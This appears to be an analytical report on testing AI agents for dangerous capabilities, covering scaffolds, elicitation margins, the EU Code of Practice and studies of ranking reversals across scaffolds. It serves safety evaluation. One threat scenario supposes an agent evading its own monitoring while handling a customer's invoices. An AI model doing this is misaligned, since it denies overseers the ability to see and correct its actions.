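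Comparison with a world without the model does not limit the attacker's skill or patience, however. For that, an evaluator has to name an actor, a budget and a period:

worst-case score = highest score that the named actor could reach with the stated budget before the period ends

Suppose the actor is a criminal group with three programmers, $50,000 for computing and no access to the weights. The threshold for this threat is 75%, and the developer will test again in six months. Model A scores 62% in the best scaffold tested so far. The evaluators give three programmers the same budget, and they raise the score to 66% on 200 new tasks. The evaluators then build up the margin:

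- Chance could have made the measured score too low. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.3 points, and a one-sided 95% allowance is about 5.5 points.
- Scaffolds will improve before the next test. If similar models have recently gained about one point a month from new public scaffolds, six months adds 6 points.

The total is 66 + 5.5 + 6, or 77.5%, so the group could plausibly reach the threshold and the model needs stronger safeguards. If the developer tested every three months, the total would be 74.5%, and the model would narrowly pass. More frequent testing allows a smaller margin, as long as the developer can act on the results.

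If the developer publishes the weights, testing again in three months would no longer help, because the developer could not add safeguards to copies that other people hold. The period would have to cover the whole time the model remains useful to the group. Over two years, the same improvement of one point a month would add 24 points and bring the total to 95.5%. Assuming a steady rate over so long a period is crude, but even a third of that rate would bring the total to 79.5%. The same model could therefore pass if it is offered only as an online service but fail if its weights are published. The developer would also lose control of stolen weights, so the length of the period should depend on how good the developer's security is.

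Even for an online service, evaluators should be careful about assuming that an attacker's own money limits their computing budget. The hacktivist Anthropic described ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at the owner's expense. ShinyHunters affiliates also switched to victims' keys when they found them. An evaluator who based the hacktivist's computing budget on what one private individual could afford would have set it too low.

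The group can also use other people's work. Suppose 100 independent teams each have a 2% chance of finding a scaffold that adds ten points within six months. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). If a successful team publishes its scaffold, the criminal group can download it for free. The budget in the definition should therefore cover the group's own work on top of the best public tools it could find. Anthropic's phrase "widely accessible" roughly captured this in 2025.

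A developer that names the actor its evaluation assumes has some room to choose a convenient one. If it assumes an unskilled criminal with $500, it will clear almost any model. Publishing the actor, budget and period before testing would let outsiders see the choice and compare it with reports of what real attackers have built, but would tell them nothing about the scaffold the evaluators used.

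## The case for reporting every condition and matching the test to the threat

On the fourth view, the developer publishes the model's full scaffold profile because no single set of test conditions suits every threat. Each threat scenario, a short account of who or what might cause harm, with what access, and how, then determines which score to compare with the threshold. For example, a criminal group with $50,000 and six months can search for a better scaffold, while an agent that evades its own monitoring as it processes a customer's invoices does so in whatever product the customer bought.

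### One table, several verdicts

The invented trial of three models in four scaffolds shows how much the condition matters. The table compares the scores with a threshold of 55 per cent.

| Condition | A | B | C | Over 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, shared loop | 40 | 48 | 34 | None |
| S2, planner | 44 | 46 | 38 | None |
| S3, commercial harness | 62 | 42 | 40 | A |
| S4, security scaffold | 50 | 60 | 44 | B |
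| Mean of the four | 49 | 49 | 39 | None |
| Best known score | 62 | 60 | 44 | A and B |
| Best known score plus 15 points | 77 | 75 | 59 | A, B and C |

A regulator who relied on the shared loop or the mean would clear all three models. One who used the commercial harness would stop A and clear B, while one who used the security scaffold would clear A and stop B. C never scores above 44, so a regulator would clear it with a margin of ten points but not with a margin of twelve.

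To choose among these verdicts, an evaluator has to ask who could use which scaffolds. Suppose any customer can use the first three, but the developer gives the security scaffold only to vetted security firms, and outsiders could not easily build an equivalent. An ordinary customer who turns to crime has only the three public scaffolds, and with the best of those, only model A exceeds the threshold. A thief who takes over a vetted firm's account can use all four, which puts model B over the threshold too. If the threat is a well-funded group with months to improve on the best scaffold, the 15-point margin applies and all three models need stronger safeguards.

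The scenarios also show which safeguards to add. B is dangerous only in the security scaffold, so the developer might reduce the risk by vetting firms more strictly and protecting their accounts. A needs safeguards that cover every customer. The highest known scores, 62 and 60, would not reveal that difference.

Matching the test to the threat changes little if an attacker can obtain every scaffold in the profile. The relevant result is then the best known score, or the worst case if the attacker can also build a better scaffold. The fourth view leads to a different result only where something limits which scaffolds people can or do use.

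### The European code of practice

The European Union has a rule close to this view. Its AI Act obliges companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared a voluntary code, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025 and later confirmed as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

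The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, starts with scenarios, which a company that signs must write for each systemic risk it identifies. The company must always include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The chapter covers models rather than finished products, but its preamble commits companies to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them.

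Appendix 3.2 sets the test conditions. Companies have to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, adjusting such things as scaffolding, tools and computing budget, and at a minimum they must meet two requirements:

1. They match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario.
2. They match the expected use of the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding or tools. This covers products that the company is planning or considering. It also covers products that already use similar models, if the company knows of them and cannot rule out a similar use of its own.

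A company has to meet both requirements. Suppose most of B's customers will run it in the commercial harness. A company that tested B only there would report 42% and meet the second requirement, but it would fail the first if a relevant attacker could get the security scaffold, where B scores 60%. A company that tested A only in the security scaffold would make the opposite mistake, because A scores 50% there and 62% in the harness its customers use.

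The chapter draws on all four views. State-of-the-art elicitation is close to the best known condition, and expected use is a typical condition. Companies must also add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, as a worst-case rule would. In their report to the AI Office, they must include all the results relevant to understanding the risk, explain how they elicited the model, and compare its scores across evaluation settings. If a company treats each scaffold as a setting, that comparison is a scaffold profile.

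Appendix 3.2 does not specify an attacker's skill, budget or time. Samwald and colleagues do define an attacker in detail when they cover protecting models from theft. Companies have to guard against a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major attack infrastructure already in place. For testing, the chapter gives only a figure for the evaluators' time, suggesting that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A team that tested for those four weeks could fall well short of what a group with several months could achieve. If the AI Office adopted the theft definition for elicitation in cyberattack scenarios, it could check a company's effort against that standard.

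Guidance that the European Commission published in October 2026 deals with other parts of the code. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk, and *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. Companies therefore still have much freedom to choose test conditions. California's SB 53 gives them even more, since it requires large developers to publish how they assess dangerous capabilities but does not prescribe scaffolds or a level of elicitation.

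As a result, tests are hard to compare. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, finds that companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats in their biological evaluations. Those evaluations have also focused largely on the standard public product, with less consistent attention to other settings that may change the risk, such as "trusted access" programmes for selected customers. The vetted firms in the invented example are in such a programme, and an evaluation of the public product alone would miss B's highest score.

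### When a crossover makes a model "similarly safe"

Capability thresholds apply to one model at a time, but the European code also has a rule that compares two models, and a crossover can decide the outcome of that comparison.

Under Appendix 2.2, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to a particular risk. The reference can be a model that has been through the code's full assessment with an acceptable result, or one that was on the market before the code appeared. In either case the company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

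1. The company does not foresee any materially different risk scenario for it.
2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in design, capabilities or safeguards, could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

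A model that qualifies is exempt from several outside checks. The company does not have to have independent evaluators test it for that risk before release, give such evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates the code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

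Suppose B is the reference model and the company wants to release A. In the shared loop, A scores 40 and B scores 48, so A meets the second condition, as it also does in the planner and the security scaffold. In the commercial harness, A scores 62 against B's 42 and clearly fails it. If the company ran its benchmarks only in the shared loop, it could release A without external evaluation, even though A outscores B by 20 points in a product that any customer can use.

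Averaging the scaffolds would not help, because both models average 49 and each would qualify as similarly safe to the other. Comparing the models' best known scores works better, but its validity depends on the scenario. With A as the reference, B qualifies because its best score is 60 and A's is 62. That conclusion is fair if the attacker could have used A in the commercial harness anyway. But it is wrong if the attacker is a dishonest employee of a vetted firm who can run models only in the security scaffold, where B scores ten points more than A.

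Unequal elicitation can produce the same error without any crossover. If the company spent weeks finding B's 60% in the security scaffold and then ran A once in the shared loop, A would pass by 20 points. Extra work on the reference model raises the score the new model must stay below. A company that wants a cautious comparison should work at least as hard on the new model.

The third condition might catch A, but it covers only known differences. A company that has never run A in the commercial harness can honestly say it does not know that A gains far more from it than B does. The code's glossary allows a stricter reading, because it counts a model with different tools as a different version and applies the comparison to one version at a time. On that reading, a finding about A in the shared loop would not carry over to A in a harness with other tools. The AI Office could confirm this reading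 in guidance.

Showing that an increase is "negligible" also takes many tasks. Suppose two models each score about 50% and negligible means less than two points. Even if their measured scores are identical, ruling out a two-point increase with 95% confidence takes about 3,400 separate tasks per model. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce that number, but a light benchmark of 200 tasks will rarely be enough.

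These problems also arise outside European law. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which is about model behavior rather than capability, explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. In capability testing, the scaffold is part of the test. A better similarity rule would require testing both models, with similar effort, in every scaffold that the scenario allows, and would require the new model not to exceed the reference in any of them. A and B would then each fail when compared with the other.

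A new scaffold can also undo a finding after release. If it makes the reference model dangerous, that model no longer qualifies as a reference, and the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. So companies that rely on an old reference model should retest it as scaffolds improve.

### Acting on an uncertain score

Even after the scenario determines the test condition, the evaluator has only an estimate of the model's score. A rule for acting on that estimate can start from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes: adding safeguards the model does not need (C_false) and leaving out safeguards it does need (C_miss). Let p be the probability that the model's true score in that condition is over the threshold.

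expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_false

expected cost of not acting = p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false. Moving the terms with p to one side gives the rule:

act when p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. The developer should add safeguards whenever the chance that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%, even if it is probably below. The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so nobody has to put a value on a catastrophe as long as they can say roughly how much worse it would be than a wasted precaution.

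C_miss should count only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus the cost of the safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost €1 million and would prevent €10 million of harm if the model is over the threshold. A false alarm wastes €1 million and a miss loses a net €9 million, which gives the 10% cut-off. If the safeguards would prevent only half as much harm, a miss loses a net €4 million and the cut-off rises to 20%. Weaker safeguards are therefore worth adding only when the model is more likely to be over the threshold, though a developer with only weak safeguards should probably look for better ones.

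A scored 62% in the commercial harness and 50% in the security scaffold, with 200 tasks in each. If we had no firm expectation beforehand, the probability that its true score is over 55% is about 98% in the commercial harness and about 8% in the security scaffold. If safeguards are required when this probability exceeds 10%, only the result in the commercial harness triggers them.

The rule discourages developers from testing less to avoid a bad result. If A had scored the same 50% on only 50 tasks, the probability would be about 24%, and the developer would have to act. The developer has to act at a measured score of about 50.5% or higher with 200 tasks, and at 46% or higher with 50. Running more tasks narrows the gap between the score that triggers action and the threshold.

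Evaluators can use the same reasoning to decide how large an allowance to make for chance. In the earlier example of a criminal group, they added enough points to give 95% one-sided confidence. This sets the cut-off for acting at a probability of 5%, which is right if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. For an accident that the developer could quickly notice and reverse, a ratio of three might be enough, and the cut-off would be 25%. For a biological attack, a ratio of 99 would lower it to 1%.

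People will disagree about these ratios but often still reach the same decision. If one official thinks a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is twenty times as bad, their cut-offs are about 17% and 5%. Both would act on A's 98% in the commercial harness, but only the second would act on its 8% in the security scaffold. Running more tasks might resolve that disagreement.

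The part of p that comes from chance variation is easy to estimate. Model C's best score is 44%, and with 200 tasks the probability that its true score in that scaffold exceeds 55% is only about 0.1%. The main uncertainty is whether somebody will find a scaffold that adds more than 11 points before the next test. Under a 10% cut-off, C needs safeguards if the evaluators put the probability of that at 20%, but not if they put it at 5%. Adding a flat 15 points treats such a gain as certain. An explicit probability is still a guess, but other people can challenge it and compare it with how often past scaffolds produced gains of that size.

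### What to report

A report in a fixed format would let outsiders repeat this reasoning with their own thresholds and ratios. The table shows the entries for A in the ordinary-customer scenario. The details, like the scores, are invented.

| Entry | Example for Model A |
|---|---|
| Scaffolds and versions | Shared loop 2.3; planner 1.0; commercial harness, May release; security scaffold 0.9; a list of tools for each |
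| Budgets | Four million tokens and one attempt per task; two engineer-weeks of tuning per scaffold |
| Every score, with its 95% interval | Shared loop 40 (33–47); planner 44 (37–51); commercial harness 62 (55–69); security scaffold 50 (43–57) |
| Failed runs | Nine of 200 runs crashed in the commercial harness and count as failures; the score without them is 65; no crashes elsewhere |
| Condition used, and why | The highest of the first three scaffolds, because any customer can run them |
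| Rule and verdict | Threshold 55; act above 10%; the probability is about 98%, so A needs stronger safeguards |

The form lists versions and failed runs because product updates and software crashes can change a score. When the report includes every score, a reader who prefers a threshold of 45 can see, without running a new test, that A exceeds it in two scaffolds. The same form would show that B exceeds it in three and C in none.

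Companies already send much of this to the AI Office. They have to supply the results, an account of elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples would help the office tell a crash from a failure of reasoning. But the code doesn't prescribe a layout, and GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps with biological work. GovAI also wants companies to link each capability threshold to a named response, which could go in the last row of the form.

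The public will see less, because under the code companies publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A public version of the form could replace the name of the security scaffold with a general description and keep the scores, intervals and budgets.

### The convenient number

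The obvious objection to a profile is that it gives a developer more numbers to choose from. Four of A's five figures (its four scores and their mean) are below 55%. A company that wanted to release A without stronger safeguards could publish all five and argue that the shared loop or the mean best represents ordinary use. Under a best-score rule, it would at least have to explain why the 62% should be discounted.

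Companies make other choices of this kind. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that they decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The code partly achieves this by requiring companies to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. However, a record of a decision doesn't prove that the company made it before seeing the scores.

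The remedy is to fix the scenario, the condition and the rule before testing. A developer would proceed as follows:

1. Describe the scenario, including who might act, what access they have and what harm they could do.
2. List the scaffolds and budgets that the scenario calls for, and state how to combine the scores. For a misuse actor who can choose freely, this means taking the highest.
3. Set the threshold and the ratio of costs.
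4. Lodge the dated plan with the AI Office or another outside body.
5. Run the tests and report every score, along with any departure from the plan.

If the developer of A had written "the highest score in any scaffold open to customers" in its plan, the 62% would have counted, whatever the other figures were. If the plan contains details that could help an attacker, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would no longer match the plan if anyone changed the text. Outsiders could not read the plan, but an inspector who saw it later could confirm that it was the original.

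The drawback of a fixed plan is that scaffolds improve, so a list from January may be out of date by June. A one-way rule solves most of this problem. The developer may add scaffolds or raise budgets at any time, but may not remove a scaffold or lower a budget once testing has begun. New evidence can then make the verdict stricter but not more lenient. If a defect makes a score invalid, the developer would repair the scaffold and rerun the test instead of dropping the scaffold. Under the code, companies likewise update their reports when a model gains tools or computing power, or when people start using it in materially different ways.

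The code's list of compulsory risks would prevent a developer from leaving out cyberattacks, but not from assuming a conveniently weak attacker, so the plan also needs an outside reviewer with the authority to object. It would also help to give outsiders access to the testing itself. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. Topics include how evaluators could widen the scope of an assessment once it is under way, and who would settle a dispute about it. An evaluator with that access could find out whether the developer had left a scaffold out of the plan because the model had already scored too high with it.

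## How often model rankings change with the scaffold

Ranking models in one standard scaffold makes sense if the order would be much the same in another. The more often the order changes, the stronger the case for searching several scaffolds or publishing a full profile. In 2026, several teams measured how often it changes, and their results seem to conflict.

The *reversal rate* makes most of these studies comparable. It is the share of all comparisons of two models across two scaffolds in which one model scores higher in the first scaffold and the other scores higher in the second. The rate is 0% when the scaffold never affects the order of the models, and 50% when the order in one scaffold does not help predict the order in another. Bulut's results on SWE-bench Verified include two reversals in 15 comparisons, a rate of 13%. Chance also produces reversals, especially between nearly equal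 models, so a high rate alone does not prove that the scaffold matters.

### Five models in three scaffolds

Starace ran five models on 53 easier (Level 1) and 86 harder (Level 2) GAIA questions, three times each, in three scaffolds. The first was the plain ReAct loop. In the second, Planner-Actor-Rater (PAR), a planner sets out the next steps, an actor carries them out and a rater decides whether the answer is good enough. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

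The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The main figures count failed runs as wrong, and the figures in brackets exclude runs that a software fault spoiled.

| Model | ReAct, L1 | PAR, L1 | Planner-executor, L1 | ReAct, L2 | PAR, L2 | Planner-executor, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9 | 45.9 (48.3) | 22.6 (23.4) | 31.4 | 42.6 (50.7) | 22.5 (24.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0 | 73.0 (78.9) | 73.0 (79.5) | 52.3 | 62.0 (74.4) | 59.7 (71.0) |
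| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0 | 76.1 (80.7) | 70.4 (83.6) | 55.8 | 69.8 (83.7) | 65.5 (82.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Anthropic's servers returned an error code that the company's own software library did not recognise, which spoiled 314 runs. All of these runs used Claude models and none used ReAct, so excluding them doubles Opus's gap between PAR and ReAct on Level 2 from 14 points to 28.

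When failed runs are counted as wrong, the leading model changed in 2 of the 30 Level 2 comparisons (7%). Both reversals involve Gemini and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 7.0 and 2.7 points in the first two scaffolds and trailed by 3.8 in the third, but the last difference is smaller than its standard error of about 5 points.

Excluding the spoiled runs raises the rate to 20%, because Opus then changes places with two models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. It trails GPT-5.5 by 20.6 points in ReAct, where their 95% intervals do not overlap, and leads by 5.8 points in PAR, which is only about 1.1 standard errors. It trails Gemini by 13.6 points in ReAct (2.3 standard errors) and leads by 8.5 in PAR (1.5 standard errors). These rough calculations treat the models' scores as independent, but all the models answered the same questions, so a paired analysis would probably give smaller errors and might confirm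 the reversal with Gemini. However, the fault occurred when a model tried to fetch a web page, so Opus's remaining runs may have been on easier questions. On Level 1, every reversal depends on a lead of less than five points in at least one scaffold. No reversal in the experiment is therefore clear in both scaffolds.

The evidence for an interaction is much stronger. Starace fitted a regression that predicts the chance of a correct answer from the model, the scaffold, the level and the question. He then added the (5 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 8 terms that let each scaffold affect each model differently. If the scaffolds affected all models alike, the improvement in fit, a chi-squared statistic, would average 8 and exceed 26 about once in a thousand experiments. The actual improvement was 82.95, or 122.18 without the spoiled runs. The regression probably treats the three attempts at each question as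 more independent than they were, but dividing 82.95 by three to allow for this still gives about 28, which is above 26.

ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Any comparison with ReAct, including Opus's 28-point gap, therefore mixes the effect of the loop with the effect of the tools. PAR and planner-then-executor had identical tools, and the model-by-scaffold interaction is still clear between them. On Level 2, Haiku's score fell by 20.2 points (95% interval 11.6 to 28.7) from PAR to planner-then-executor, while Gemini's rose by 10.9 (3.5 to 18.6). Gemini was already far ahead, so the order stayed the same.

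Before collecting data, Starace predicted that stronger models would vary less between scaffolds. The prediction failed. With the spoiled runs excluded, Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap between scaffolds. However, he measured each gap as the highest score minus the lowest, which can't be negative, so chance inflates it. For GPT-5.5 on Level 2, the interval for the gap runs from 1.9 to 13.2 points and seems to rule out zero, but the interval for the direct difference between the same two scaffolds runs from −1.6 to 13.2 and includes zero. Opus's gap, with an interval from 21 to 36 points, is too large for this inflation to matter.

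### Separating the sources of variation

Hardy and colleagues used generalizability theory, the method from educational testing. Suppose several examiners each grade several essays by every student. A student's average may be high because the student writes well, because one topic suited them, or because one examiner likes their style. The theory estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in marks. With models as students, tasks as essays and scaffolds as examiners, four of these *variance components* affect the ranking of models:

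- M, the variation between the models' overall averages
- MT, the variation in how well particular tasks suit particular models
- MS, the variation in how well particular scaffolds suit particular models, which is the interaction
- E, everything left over, including chance.

The reliability of a ranking is the share of the variation between the models' measured scores that comes from M. With t tasks and s scaffolds, it is

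model reliability = M ÷ (M + MT/t + MS/s + E/(t × s))

The scaffold effect does not appear, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Hardy and colleagues also define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely the models' scores in one scaffold match their scores in another on the same tasks:

inter-scaffold reliability = (M + MT/t) ÷ (M + MT/t + MS + E/t)

MT/t counts towards agreement here because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so tasks that happen to favour one model favour it under both.

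Take M = 0.6, MT = 0.8, MS = 0.4 and E = 3.3, with 50 tasks and two scaffolds. Model reliability is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.016 + 0.2 + 0.033), or 0.71. Inter-scaffold reliability is 0.616 ÷ (0.616 + 0.4 + 0.066), or 0.57. If the effects follow a bell curve, a standard formula converts the second figure into an expected reversal rate:

reversal rate = ½ − arcsin(inter-scaffold reliability) ÷ π

For 0.57 the rate is about 31%, so a reliability that sounds respectable still leaves nearly a third of comparisons reversed.

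Hardy and colleagues estimated the components from 29,923 attempts at tasks on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 13 scaffolds and 54 models (a model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two). Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, they worked with the logarithm of the odds of success instead of percentages. The estimated reliability of model rankings ranges from 0.148 to 0.841 across the benchmarks. The same attempts give a higher range, 0.935 to 0.994, for rankings of fixed model–scaffold systems, because MS counts as signal in a ranking of complete systems but as error in a ranking of models.

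Inter-scaffold reliability was lowest on Online Mind2Web (0.151) and highest on CORE-Bench Hard (0.852). By the formula above, these values correspond to reversal rates of about 45% and 18%. The 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online Mind2Web (reversal rates of 50% to 30%) and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard (28% to 10%).

The intervals are wide because the leaderboard has few scaffolds per benchmark. Six of the nine benchmarks have two scaffolds and the other three have three, and on some benchmarks most models ran in only one. On USACO, 13 models form 14 model–scaffold pairs, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two models did. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on a single benchmark, and many of those were designed for that benchmark.

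Hardy and colleagues also fitted all nine benchmarks together, which makes better use of the few models and scaffolds that recur. They estimated a standard deviation of 0.36 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.61) for the general model–scaffold interaction, and a further 0.55 (0.24 to 0.79) for interactions specific to one benchmark. The standard deviation of differences between models is 0.78 in general, with a further 0.52 specific to each benchmark. With these central estimates and many tasks, the formula for inter-scaffold reliability gives about 0.67 for an average benchmark, which corresponds to a reversal rate of about 27%. This figure is rough, but the interaction does not look like a product of chance alone.

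### Why more tasks help so little

When a ranking is in doubt, adding scaffolds can help more than adding tasks. In the formula for model reliability, more tasks shrink MT/t and E/(t × s) but leave MS/s unchanged. In the worked example, which has 50 tasks and two scaffolds, doubling the scaffolds would raise reliability from 0.71 to 0.82, while even unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.75.

Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding unlimited tasks of the same kind to the leaderboard's benchmarks would raise model reliability by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode are the only benchmarks where reliability could exceed 0.75 through extra tasks alone.

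These ceilings depend on which models are compared. If the models are close in ability, M is small and reliability is low however good the benchmark is. Low reliability can therefore mean either that scaffolds change the ranking or that the models differ little in ability. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and say their results apply to current leaderboards and the models now on them.

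### Two more sets of reversals

Gundlach and colleagues also analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so their results mostly repeat the evidence that Hardy and colleagues used. They counted reversals directly instead of estimating components. On GAIA, the order of two models reversed between two scaffolds about 42% of the time. On SciCode, the rankings mostly stayed the same.

Part of the 42% is probably due to chance. A single attempt at each of GAIA's 165 questions gives a score with a standard error of nearly four points when the success rate is near one half. Models within a few points of each other would often switch ranks if someone repeated the test in the same scaffold. The leaderboard has too few repeated runs to show how often this happens.

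The two analyses also seem to contradict each other on CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues found a negative correlation between model rankings in CORE-Agent and in Claude Code, while Hardy and colleagues found higher inter-scaffold reliability there than on any other benchmark. This is probably because only Claude models have Claude Code results. A correlation across a few models from one developer can easily turn negative by chance or because of one unusual result, whereas Hardy and colleagues' estimate draws on 34 models and three scaffolds.

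The τ-bench comparison in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (September 2026) uses separate data, but covers only 15 customer-service tasks for each of three models in each of four scaffolds. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The scaffold accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. With only 180 results, chance alone could produce about 1.7% and 1.1% respectively, so the comparison cannot establish that the scaffold matters more. One of the four scaffolds was also the flawed few-shot scaffold whose results Kapoor and colleagues discarded.

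### The rankings that Ndzomga found stable

On the other side, Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, covers eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, and reports that rank order stays stable under changes of scaffold while scores become harder to predict. Starace cites this among earlier work on rank preservation. It would be easy to conclude that crossovers are rare, but Ndzomga was testing whether a few tasks can stand in for a whole benchmark. The test for changes of scaffold works as follows:

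1. Set aside every agent that uses one particular scaffold.
2. Among the remaining agents, find the tasks that between 30% and 70% of them solve.
3. Rank the agents from step 1 on those tasks alone.
4. Compare that ranking with the same agents' ranking on the full benchmark.

An agent here is a fixed pair of model and scaffold, and it uses the same scaffold in both rankings, so comparing them cannot show whether models change places between scaffolds. In the invented trial of three models in four scaffolds, a well-chosen subset of tasks would rank Model A above Model B in the commercial harness and B above A in the security scaffold. The subset's ranking in each scaffold would match the full benchmark's perfectly, even though the models had swapped places between scaffolds.

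Ndzomga's evidence that a smaller set of tasks can preserve rankings under a new scaffold is fairly strong. With the best task-selection method for each benchmark, the rankings from the smaller and full sets agreed on 90% of pairs. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The evidence is limited, though, because 23 of the 33 scaffolds come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The other seven benchmarks, all from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, have only two scaffolds each.

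The finding complements Hardy and colleagues' work. If half the tasks rank agents almost as well as the full set, an evaluator can run fewer tasks per scaffold and test more scaffolds. But the method doesn't suit testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold. For a new scaffold, it predicted scores on the full set much less accurately than it predicted ranks, and Ndzomga advises against using the shorter test to measure a model's absolute capability.

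### Studies in which the model matters most

IBM's Exgentic, an evaluation of general-purpose agents, provides more direct evidence that scaffolds matter little. The choice of model accounted for 28.2% of the variance in the results, and the choice of agent architecture accounted for 0.6%.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result. Its regression estimates how much each model and each scaffold adds to a score after allowing for the difficulty of the benchmark. The best and worst models differ by 45 percentage points, and the best and worst scaffolds by 9, so the range for models is 5.2 times as large. The data are separate from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's, but the regression has no interaction term. It therefore assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and can't show whether model rankings change with the scaffold. Hardy and colleagues also count only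 18 of the 36 possible pairings of nine models and four scaffolds in Harbor-Index.

A scaffold can have no average effect and still reverse a ranking. Suppose three models score as follows in two scaffolds.

| Model | First scaffold | Second scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 50 |
| Y | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 20 | 20 |

Both scaffolds average 43.3, so the scaffold alone explains none of the variance. The model explains 94% and the interaction 6%, but the two best models still change places between scaffolds. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the scaffold effect and the interaction into a "harness share", which is 6% here. Exgentic's 0.6% for architecture is therefore good evidence that no architecture was much better than the others on average, but weak evidence about whether model rankings reverse.

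Gundlach and colleagues, by contrast, found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did, after adjusting for the benchmark and the cost of each run. Stronger models usually cost more, so this adjustment probably attributes some of the model's effect to cost. *Doc2Harness* (2026) reports an intermediate result from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, where the choice of scaffold shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model shifted them by 29.4.

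*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three production scaffolds across seven models and, unlike most of the other studies, also repeated runs in the same scaffold. Changing the scaffold altered about as many task outcomes as repeating a run did. No scaffold led on average, but some did better or worse with particular models. The scaffold that trailed by the most with one model led by the most with another. In one pairing, the scaffold failed to continue after the model's response was cut off. The recommendation to evaluators is to report a rerun beside every difference between scaffolds.

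### Ten models in seven scaffolds

Data from one large experiment can reproduce most of this disagreement. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in each of seven scaffolds on the same 274 office and software tasks, such as cleaning sales data or updating a code repository. Programs checked the files each agent produced and gave partial credit, but an agent scored zero if it disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action. The table shows average scores out of 100, with scaffolds ordered from highest to lowest overall average.

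| Model | OpenCode | Hermes | Codex | OpenClaw | Claude Code | Goose | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1 | 68.4 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 68.5 | 69.6 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.9 | 68.0 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.5 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
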